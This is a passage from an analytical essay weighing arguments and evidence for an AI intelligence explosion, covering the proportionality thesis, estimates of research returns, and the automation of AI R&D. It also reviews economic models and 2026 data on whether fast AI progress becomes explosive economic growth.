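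Walsh also objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He argues that human ability covers a wide range of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards, and that nothing in the history of science suggests runaway growth should start at our place on it. Chalmers can accept this, because he notes that a system well below the human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the more general point that feedback becomes self-amplifying when its strength crosses a threshold, which doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. This answers Walsh's objection, but it also removes the reason for supposing that an explosion must begin when machines match people.

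Kevin Kelly, who had criticised Kurzweil's chart of milestones, denies that intelligence lies on a single spectrum. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that it has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but neither can be ranked above or below people overall. In 2026, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter also objected to a single scale of intelligence.

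Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection. His argument requires only that one ability amplify itself and that gains in it lead to gains in others. Programming is an example of a self-amplifying ability, because a better programmer can create a system that programs better still. The reply works, because nobody needs a universal scale to say that one programmer is better than another. But it makes the consequences of an explosion less certain. Machines could become extremely good at programming while their other abilities improved much more slowly, and Chalmers himself thinks design ability is more likely to lead to skill in science than to happiness.

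### The proportionality thesis

The third premise, which takes AI+ to AI++, contains the explosion. Chalmers supposes that the first machine to surpass its makers does so by a certain proportion, then builds a successor that surpasses it by at least the same proportion, and so on. This assumes what he calls the "proportionality thesis", that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because a hundred steps of 10 percent each would multiply ability almost 14,000 times.

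Without the proportionality thesis, Good's conclusion does not follow. If the first machine improves on its makers by 10 percent and each later gain is half the previous one, every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Good was therefore wrong to write "unquestionably". Chalmers saw diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he responded to 26 contributors and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

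His own support for it is fairly thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and suggests that a small difference in design ability produced a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed the computer and the average person designed nothing important. But Turing also had excellent teachers, a century of mathematical logic to build on and a wartime government that badly wanted codes broken. A man with the same brain in a village without schools would not have designed a computer.

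François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence is bound to a body, an environment and a culture, and that a better brain soon runs into limits set by the other three. He points out that many people with extremely high scores on intelligence tests achieve nothing remarkable, and that no individual has ever designed an AI system alone, because doing so takes a whole civilisation with its libraries, tools and markets. Civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for centuries, yet Chollet thinks science has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

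Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved for the problems of early hunter-gatherers but have since coped with rockets and quantum physics, so intelligence can't be tied very tightly to its original surroundings. Chollet later created the ARC tests, and AI systems' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 supports Yudkowsky's point. Chollet's argument is also strongest against a single, isolated AI, but an AI company could have very many systems working with its code, data and computers. His evidence about science is harder to answer, because it suggests that even a civilisation of researchers gets diminishing returns.

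Other critics expect machines to reach a limit. Jeff Hawkins, who also points to hardware limits, told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that an intelligent machine would need training in each field, as a person does, and that training takes time. Walsh adds that the work required for some problems grows too fast for any computer to keep up. If a program checks every possible route between 15 towns, a thousandfold increase in speed would let it handle only about two more towns in the same time.

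Nobody seriously disputes that limits exist, but these critics have not shown that they lie near the human level. Walsh admits he has no reason to think they do, though he sees no reason to place them far above it either. Programs also find excellent routes between thousands of towns by using shortcuts instead of checking every possibility. Hawkins claims that self-improving machines would reach the limits only a little sooner, but that does not settle the matter. If machines reached in two years a level that people would otherwise have reached in fifty, a limit would do little to reassure anyone who was relying on those fifty years.

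### Thorstad on the burden of proof

Thorstad thinks believers in an explosion have underestimated how strong their claim is. Exponential growth alone is often too slow for what they describe. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Nick Bostrom therefore models faster growth. In the example Thorstad quotes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough.

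Thorstad also has evidence against explosive improvement, drawn from fields where research has become less productive. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chips kept improving on schedule from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies kept adding people and money as the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first.

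Bostrom assumed that improvement would get easier as systems grew more capable. According to a forum post, *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he supported this with the history of chips and software, which suggested to him that machine intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad answers that intelligence has risen much more slowly than hardware performance, so improvement has been getting harder. They disagree partly about which scale to use. Measured by METR's task lengths, ability has been doubling every few months. The same systems show much steadier growth on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and rises by a roughly constant number of points each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor.

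Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. But his examples do not settle whether one would happen, because humans did the research in all of them. Drugs, for example, cannot discover better drugs. The number of researchers grew only as fast as people could train and pay them, whereas more capable AI systems would also be more capable researchers. Chips that doubled in capacity every two years would have improved about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014, while the difficulty of improving them rose eighteenfold. If the supply of chip designers had grown in proportion to chip capacity, it would have grown far faster than the difficulty. Proponents expect roughly this kind of growth from AI, though it is unrealistic for chips.

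### Why the exponent decides

A simple model makes the disagreement precise. Let A be the ability of AI systems, on a scale that reflects how much AI research they can do. Suppose A grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself: dA/dt = kAᵖ. The constant k sets the starting pace, and the exponent p describes the feedback. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAᵖ⁻¹. As ability rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1 (exponential growth), and rises if p is above 1 (hyperbolic growth).

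The table starts ability at 1 and its growth at 50 percent a year, compounded continuously.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Ability after 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Ability after 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| Ability after 10 years | 12 | 148 | none (infinite at year 4) |
| Time to reach 100 | 36 years | 9.2 years | 3.6 years |
| Annual growth rate on reaching 100 | 5% | 50% | 500% |

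After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart. Once ability has risen a hundredfold, the fastest case is growing a hundred times as fast as the slowest. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the third column describes at most a phase that ends when something runs short.

A critic who shows that the exponent is slightly below 1 has refuted Good's explosion but has not shown that progress will be slow. A fading process with an exponent of 0.9 would take 11.7 years to raise ability a hundredfold, and an explosive one with an exponent of 1.1 would take 7.4 years. A government would have to act quickly in either case.

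The exponent combines two opposing effects. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of their ability doubles the effective number of researchers. Suppose each doubling also makes further discoveries harder, so that the same number of researchers would produce only 70 percent of the previous growth rate in AI ability. If twice as many researchers make 50 percent more progress, the new growth rate is 0.7 × 1.5, or 105 percent of the old one, and growth speeds up. If they make only 40 percent more progress, the new rate is 98 percent of the old one, and growth slows down. Both cases have diminishing returns. Thorstad's evidence is about how much harder discoveries become, but the outcome depends equally on how much more progress twice as many researchers make.

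### What research returns and bottlenecks look like

Economists often express the balance between the two effects as a single quantity, the "returns to research effort", or r. Progress accelerates after full automation if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Its co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values for r between 1.2 and 1.9.

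If r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. The history is also hard to interpret because the number of researchers and their computing power grew together. If computing power contributed more to past progress than estimated, adding researchers will help less.

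The most important dispute of 2025 was over whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same computers. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. The answer depended on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments remain informative, it might. The scaling laws of 2020 came from extrapolating small models to large ones, so small experiments can be useful, but nobody knows whether they would reveal the next important method.

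A related problem is that some improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a company that stopped adding computing power would eventually get no benefit from new algorithms.

Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that search for discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses but waits just as long for each result. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish. Luuk also derives a limit on the advantage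 of intelligence, under which such an agent can be at most ten times as fast as one that picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses.

The cap follows largely from how Luuk defines intelligence, as the probability of choosing the best hypothesis on offer. No probability can exceed 1, so no agent can be very far ahead of a reasonably good one. But a real researcher might think of a hypothesis that was not on offer, or a quicker test. The point about waiting is stronger, but Luuk says it is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The main delay in AI research is training large models, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Automated researchers might shorten this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much they could improve it this way.

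Finally, some of the work may be hard to automate. If AI systems did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people still did the last tenth at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". For example, if the code that runs a model's calculations already uses half of what its chips can deliver, AI systems can double its efficiency only once. After that, the spurt continues only if they find another source of progress.

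### How much AI research AI does

AI systems have quickly taken over much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reports that they wrote more than 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. It also estimates that the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Claude leads work when it does the work itself under high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, who give 1 percent for March, cite the rise as evidence of rapid automation. They also mention a system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference.

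Some of these figures warrant caution. Anthropic measured its own index and used its own models to make the ratings, and the code figure, like the one in Clark's lecture, measures output rather than progress. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, though a reader of the 26 percent figure might expect one. Both findings can be true, because a company can automate a quarter of its research without getting much faster if the work that people still lead limits the overall pace.

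Self-reports are particularly unreliable. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is a good reason to doubt the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 using a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

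Tests of AI systems have had mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. The result is relevant to critics' frequent claim that machines lack research "taste", though choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good subject.

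Even GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues. More broadly, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked in a September 2026 essay where the intelligence explosion was. On his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while other scores soared. If he is right, the abilities that matter most for the feedback may be improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. But flat scores on hard tasks can hide progress, because a system that completes nine-tenths of a task scores the same as one that cannot start it.

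### Whether the loop sustains itself

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR tried to combine these pieces. They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that speeds up without anyone adding more human researchers or training computation. It depends on three links: how strongly research effort improves algorithms, how strongly better algorithms improve AI systems, and how strongly better AI systems add to research effort. The product of these three strengths must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

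For the first link, they take estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms has tripled every year and that research effort, counting both people and computers, has also roughly tripled, which gives a value of 1. For the second, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a given percentage gain in efficiency produces a fairly predictable gain in points, and get 6.5. The third link then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

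Nobody has measured the third link properly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That comes to about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same period. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

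The conclusion is reasonable but sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent per point, which the rough estimate of 9 percent would exceed. Other corrections would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of it is achieving less, and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

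Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold lies ahead and think newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are more worried about what would follow, and want governments to get data from AI companies and prepare ways to constrain an explosion before it starts. Several of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them good information and also a reason to believe the attempt will succeed.

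Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce Good's ultraintelligent machine. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once, but slowly at work whose results take months to judge. This is a testable form of Kelly's objection. Chalmers made the same point when he said that an explosion in one ability matters only if other abilities rise with it.

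Many critics and proponents now ask how strong the feedback is and what limits it. Walsh and Thorstad expected diminishing returns to keep it weak, and Chalmers hoped that proportionality would keep it strong, but neither side had measurements. Some measurements now exist, but they are so close to the threshold that a single disputed estimate can change the answer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that existing tests do not show how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. A company could find out by randomly assigning older and newer models to similar teams and comparing what they achieve. It could also publish the share of its research budget spent on running AI systems, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data.

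## Whether fast technical progress becomes fast economic change

Better AI changes most people's lives only through what companies, hospitals and households do with it. Economists therefore tend to look for a singularity in output, wages and productivity (how much an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment) rather than try to date it. Statistical agencies publish these figures regularly in fixed units, so anyone can check a claim about them. The figures also weight each kind of progress by what people spend on it. A millionfold fall in the price of a calculation does much less for an economy that spends most of its income on housing, food and medical care than it could for one that spent most of its income on calculations.

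In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The worst recession since the 1930s began about seven years after he wrote this. He left the paragraph about growth out of later reprints.

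In his 2024 book, Kurzweil concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, but he thinks the statistics leave out most of what computers provide. The computer he used as a student cost MIT $3.1 million in 1963. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to gross domestic product (GDP). He also estimates, by pricing the time Americans spent on Facebook at the minimum wage, that it was worth $287 billion to them in 2020.

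Free services have value, but this method exaggerates it. A person who would otherwise have spent the hour watching television gains only the difference in value between the service and television. As FAI points out, value that does not pass through a market also yields no tax revenue, so it cannot fund pensions.

### When half of a job gets faster

Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for calculations and five for visiting clients. If a computer makes the calculations a thousand times faster, they take 18 seconds. The whole job now takes five hours and 18 seconds, just over half the original time. Speeding up the computer further could save at most another 18 seconds.

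Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, the parts of a system that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. The law came up in 2005 in a discussion of *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), a post about Kurzweil by the Australian economist John Quiggin on the blog Crooked Timber. One reader, who sold image-processing software to printers, said the speed of their work had doubled about once a decade, not every two years, because memory and disks had improved more slowly than processors. Another reader described a light switch that sends a message to a server, which then sends messages to a controller in each lamp. Such a switch uses far more computation than the old kind to do the same job.

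Bottlenecks also affect what people spend money on. In the example, visiting clients now takes almost all the time and therefore accounts for almost all the cost. The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that the same thing happens to whole economies. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying such services, activities with slow productivity growth take a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth.

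The arithmetic applies only while the slow half remains part of the job, so a bottleneck matters less the more easily people can work around it. Email let people send messages without postal workers, though it did not make those workers any faster. If clients would accept a video call from an AI system, the five hours of visits could disappear too.

### Nordhaus's tests

For the Yale economist William Nordhaus, the central question is whether fast technical progress leads to fast economic change. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes an economy with two inputs, information capital, such as computers and software, which improves rapidly, and everything else, which he treats as labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch between them. It is above 1 if a 1 percent fall in the relative price of information leads firms to use more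 than 1 percent more of it relative to labour.

In Nordhaus's model, output grows at the rate

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L),

where g(A) is the rate at which information technology improves, g(K) is the growth of capital and g(L) is the growth of labour. The weight α is capital's share of national income, assuming competitive markets. If the elasticity is below 1, this share shrinks towards zero as computers get cheaper, and output ends up growing only as fast as labour. If it is exactly 1, the share stays the same and growth is steady. For example, if capital receives a third of income and information technology improves by 10 percent a year, output per worker eventually grows by 5 percent a year.

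If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100 percent. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated this with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and technology improving by 10 percent a year, and growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, points out that this happens even though the pace of innovation never changes. Output in this model approaches a double exponential, like Kurzweil's corrected curve for computing, so it remains finite at every date.

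Nordhaus derived six tests that should show whether the American economy was on this path.

| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and the data cannot show which side it is on | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 percent a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Weakly passed |
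| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information's share of all capital is rising | Rising, but over a century from dominating | Weakly passed |
| Official figures hide rapid productivity gains | No broad surge in industries outside information technology | Failed |

Nordhaus's last test addresses Kurzweil's complaint about the statistics. If statistical agencies were missing large improvements in the computers that businesses use, other industries would show unexplained jumps in productivity, and Nordhaus found none up to 2014. He also looked for acceleration in what people buy, using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol expected, but this shift slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

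In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent rate of increase, the United States would reach that share around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Nordhaus (2021), the version published in an economics journal, uses a somewhat different list of tests, including wages, but reaches a similar outcome. A participant in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* counts two of the seven tests as passed.

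These tests are better than a date because anyone can repeat them, and Nordhaus hoped that people would use them to track progress. His estimates of the time remaining are less convincing, since they extend slow trends at a steady pace when the model predicts acceleration. The data also come from a time when machines did only part of most jobs. This matters because, as Nordhaus explains, replacing one of an aeroplane's two pilots doubles the output per pilot, but replacing both removes the need for pilots. His tests could have detected an economic explosion already under way by about 2015, but they cannot rule out one that starts when machines become able to do the remaining tasks.

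### Quiggin's knife-edge

Quiggin reached a similar conclusion from the demand for computers. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), he remarked that his copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's time, while he could download shelves of books within minutes. He thought computing and communications were advancing rapidly while most other progress had become very slow.

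Quiggin argued that what happens next depends on how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price halves every two years. If each 1 percent fall in price raises the amount people buy by about 1.25 percent, total spending on computing grows almost sixfold in twenty years. Computing then makes up a growing share of the economy, which starts to grow as fast as the computer industry. If the amount rises by only 0.8 percent, spending falls to a quarter, computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on much as before. Steady growth of around 3 percent a year continues only if the rise stays very close to 1 percent, which is why Quiggin called it a "knife-edge".

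He suspected that the true figure was slightly above 1. But he thought it might stay close to 1, because in problems such as weather forecasting each further improvement takes many times more computation. The scaling laws for language models show the same pattern.

Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. American growth had averaged only about 2 percent a year since 2005, so neither of his extreme cases had come true. His original position was more cautious than the new title suggests. He was unconvinced by Kurzweil but would not rule out very rapid growth, and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

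### Slowing growth and more expensive ideas

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional. It brought electricity, running water, cars and antibiotics, and a country can switch from carrying water to using taps only once. He measures progress by total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional labour and capital do not explain. It rose by about 1.9 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.4 percent a year between 2004 and 2014. Computers and the internet revived its growth in between, but only for about ten years.

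Gordon expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2 percent a year until 2040. Since 2019 it has grown by closer to 2 percent a year, which makes his forecast look too pessimistic so far. But that rate is ordinary by historical standards and does not support predictions of explosive growth.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of Thorstad's figure for chips, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much research it takes to keep growth going. They estimate that the effective number of American researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen. Growth per researcher is therefore down by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. This is better evidence than Huebner's patent counts because it compares research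 effort with results such as crop yields and the number of transistors on a chip.

The figures seem to be strong evidence against Kurzweil's law that progress makes further progress easier. They are less of a problem for people who expect AI to do the research, since the supply of automated researchers could grow much faster than 5 percent a year.

### Economists who think an explosion is possible

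Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy made this argument in detail in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. For most of history, he argued, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The cycle ended when richer families began to have fewer children, which is also why world population stopped following von Foerster's curve. If AI systems could do people's work, the cycle could resume, because a richer economy could build more of them. Davidson thought explosive growth this century was plausible, provided AI could replace human workers in almost every task, including research.

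*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews the economic models, whose results depend mainly on what AI can replace. If AI only makes workers more productive, output rises but long-run growth may stay the same. If machines can replace workers in making goods, growth can be permanently faster, because building more machines takes much less time than raising and educating more workers. If machines also replace researchers, growth can keep accelerating, and in some models output becomes infinite at a finite date. As in Nordhaus's model, growth can explode only if no essential input remains scarce.

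In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson argues instead from history, which he divides into "growth modes". The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every thousand, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. Each change of mode therefore made growth roughly 60 to 250 times as fast. After a third change of similar size, the economy would double every few weeks or months, and Hanson thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause of such a change.

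Two changes are very few to generalise from, and the figure for hunter-gatherers rests on rough population estimates. But Hanson's history does show that a long period of steady growth does not rule out a sudden change. An economist in 1700 with perfect records of the previous thousand years would have had no reason to expect the Industrial Revolution and no way of telling when it would come.

The forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper compares it with a model by David Roodman, who fitted a curve to thousands of years of world output that projected an explosion this century. One participant objects that the model ignores how long periods of fast or slow growth tend to last. The world has had about 40 years of relative stagnation, and he thinks this alone should delay the projected date by at least 20 to 40 years. He adds that past acceleration may have come from population growth, which is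 now slowing. Even so, he puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 at somewhat under half on economic evidence alone.

These economists disagree more about whether some necessary task will always need a person than about mathematics. Nordhaus mentions laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories to children and choosing a president. Many parents will still want to read the stories themselves, even though a machine may well learn to do it beautifully. If people spend most of their income on things they want from other people, growth will be modest however capable machines become.

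### From invention to everyday use

Even if a machine could do every task, workplaces would still have to start using it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish four stages: "invention" of a new method, such as the language model; "innovation", which turns the method into products; "adoption", when a person or firm decides to use a product; and "diffusion", the product's spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause economic output to jump.

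Electricity is the critics' main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying existing plants. The large gains came when they rearranged factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

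Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that somebody will commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to notice. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as an input, so it partly relied on doctors having made the diagnosis.

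They also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, and it seemed to be spreading faster than personal computers had. But most users used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. A free chatbot is also much easier to try than a computer that costs thousands of dollars.

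This account fits hospitals and courts well, but software companies less so. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest. A year later AI systems were writing most of Anthropic's code. The comparison with electricity may mislead here, because a programmer can start using a new model the day it comes out, without rebuilding an office. AI might also help its own diffusion, for example by rewriting a company's old software to work with new tools.

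Daron Acemoglu's low estimate rests on similar reasoning. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable in 23 percent of those within ten years. With average cost savings of about 14 percent, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade. His inputs came from studies of early systems and now look low. But if AI could affect half of all tasks and was profitable in half of those, the same calculation would still give only 3.6 percent. A forecast of explosive growth has to assume much larger savings, new products or automated research, most of which his calculation leaves out.

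### What had changed by 2026

Noah Smith, an economics writer, now doubts that people should argue so much about an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If METR is right, AI already has a large effect inside at least one laboratory. The evidence from the rest of the economy is much more mixed.

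Software is the best place to look for a bottleneck, because AI has changed programming more than almost any other work. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Amdahl's law would give about a 30 percent increase in releases if coding was 2.8 times as fast and made up a little over a third of the work behind a release. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it.

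That calculation is only a rough check, since more coding activity does not always mean faster coding. Some of the extra code may also be useful inside companies that never release it. Still, anyone who infers economic growth from the amount of code AI writes will probably overestimate it.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would take about nine more years to reach three-quarters of firms. Adoption could speed up, as it often does early in an S-curve. But a firm that only uses AI once a fortnight to edit an email also counts, so even universal use could mean little for productivity.

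Stripe's figures are the most striking evidence of faster change. According to Kahn, the number of companies formed through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, more than doubled from January 2026, and new sign-ups were 50 percent higher than a year earlier. The typical new customer was also earning 50 percent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage, which suggests that the additional businesses were not just hobbies.

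But Stripe's customers are mostly online businesses, which are likely to benefit from AI first, and some of the increase may have come at the expense of its competitors. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed Census data and found that the number of one-person firms had risen 20 percent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. But some of the new owners may have started a business because they could not find a job, and the data count them together with people who had a good idea.

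Around the start of 2026, Elon Musk forecast double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. FAI used growth since late 2020 to calculate how unusual double-digit growth would be. Even one quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent would be far outside the trend. A quarter at 5 percent would not be, so it would be poor evidence that AI had changed the economy. If growth is still at 2 or 3 percent in the second half of 2027, the first part of Musk's forecast will have failed, however well AI systems are doing on tests.

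### Who would gain

Explosive growth could make workers rich even as their share of the economy's income shrinks to almost nothing. In Nordhaus's simulation, labour's share falls towards zero, but wages are growing by 200 percent a year by year 80 because workers are still useful and have ever more capital to work with. Anyone whom a machine can replace completely would miss out on this wage growth. Nineteenth-century businesses paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, until mechanical calculators made the skill worthless.

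If AI replaces unskilled workers, their wages fall with the price of the machines while skilled workers' pay rises sharply. Nordhaus also considers the opposite case, in which computers replace doctors and professors, and everybody does the jobs that machines can't do. Pay would be more equal among workers, but the owners of capital would still take nearly all the income. Whether other people shared in it would depend on taxes, pensions and who owned the companies.

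The bottlenecks also affect who gains. If AI makes designing drugs cheap but clinical trials stay slow, companies that can run trials will be able to charge more to run them. If anybody can write an app, the profits may go to whoever controls the app store. And if competition forces prices down, customers may get most of the benefit, as Kurzweil says they do with smartphones. In that case, little of the benefit will show up in GDP.

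For these economists, the useful questions are how fast AI will spread, which bottlenecks will slow it, and who will gain. The answers and the sensible responses will differ between industries. A health ministry that wants new drugs sooner could pay for more clinical trial capacity now, whether human-level AI arrives in 2029 or 2060. A translators' union has a more urgent problem, because translation needs no trials and customers can switch to a machine in an afternoon.

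## Whether the arrival of advanced AI can be dated

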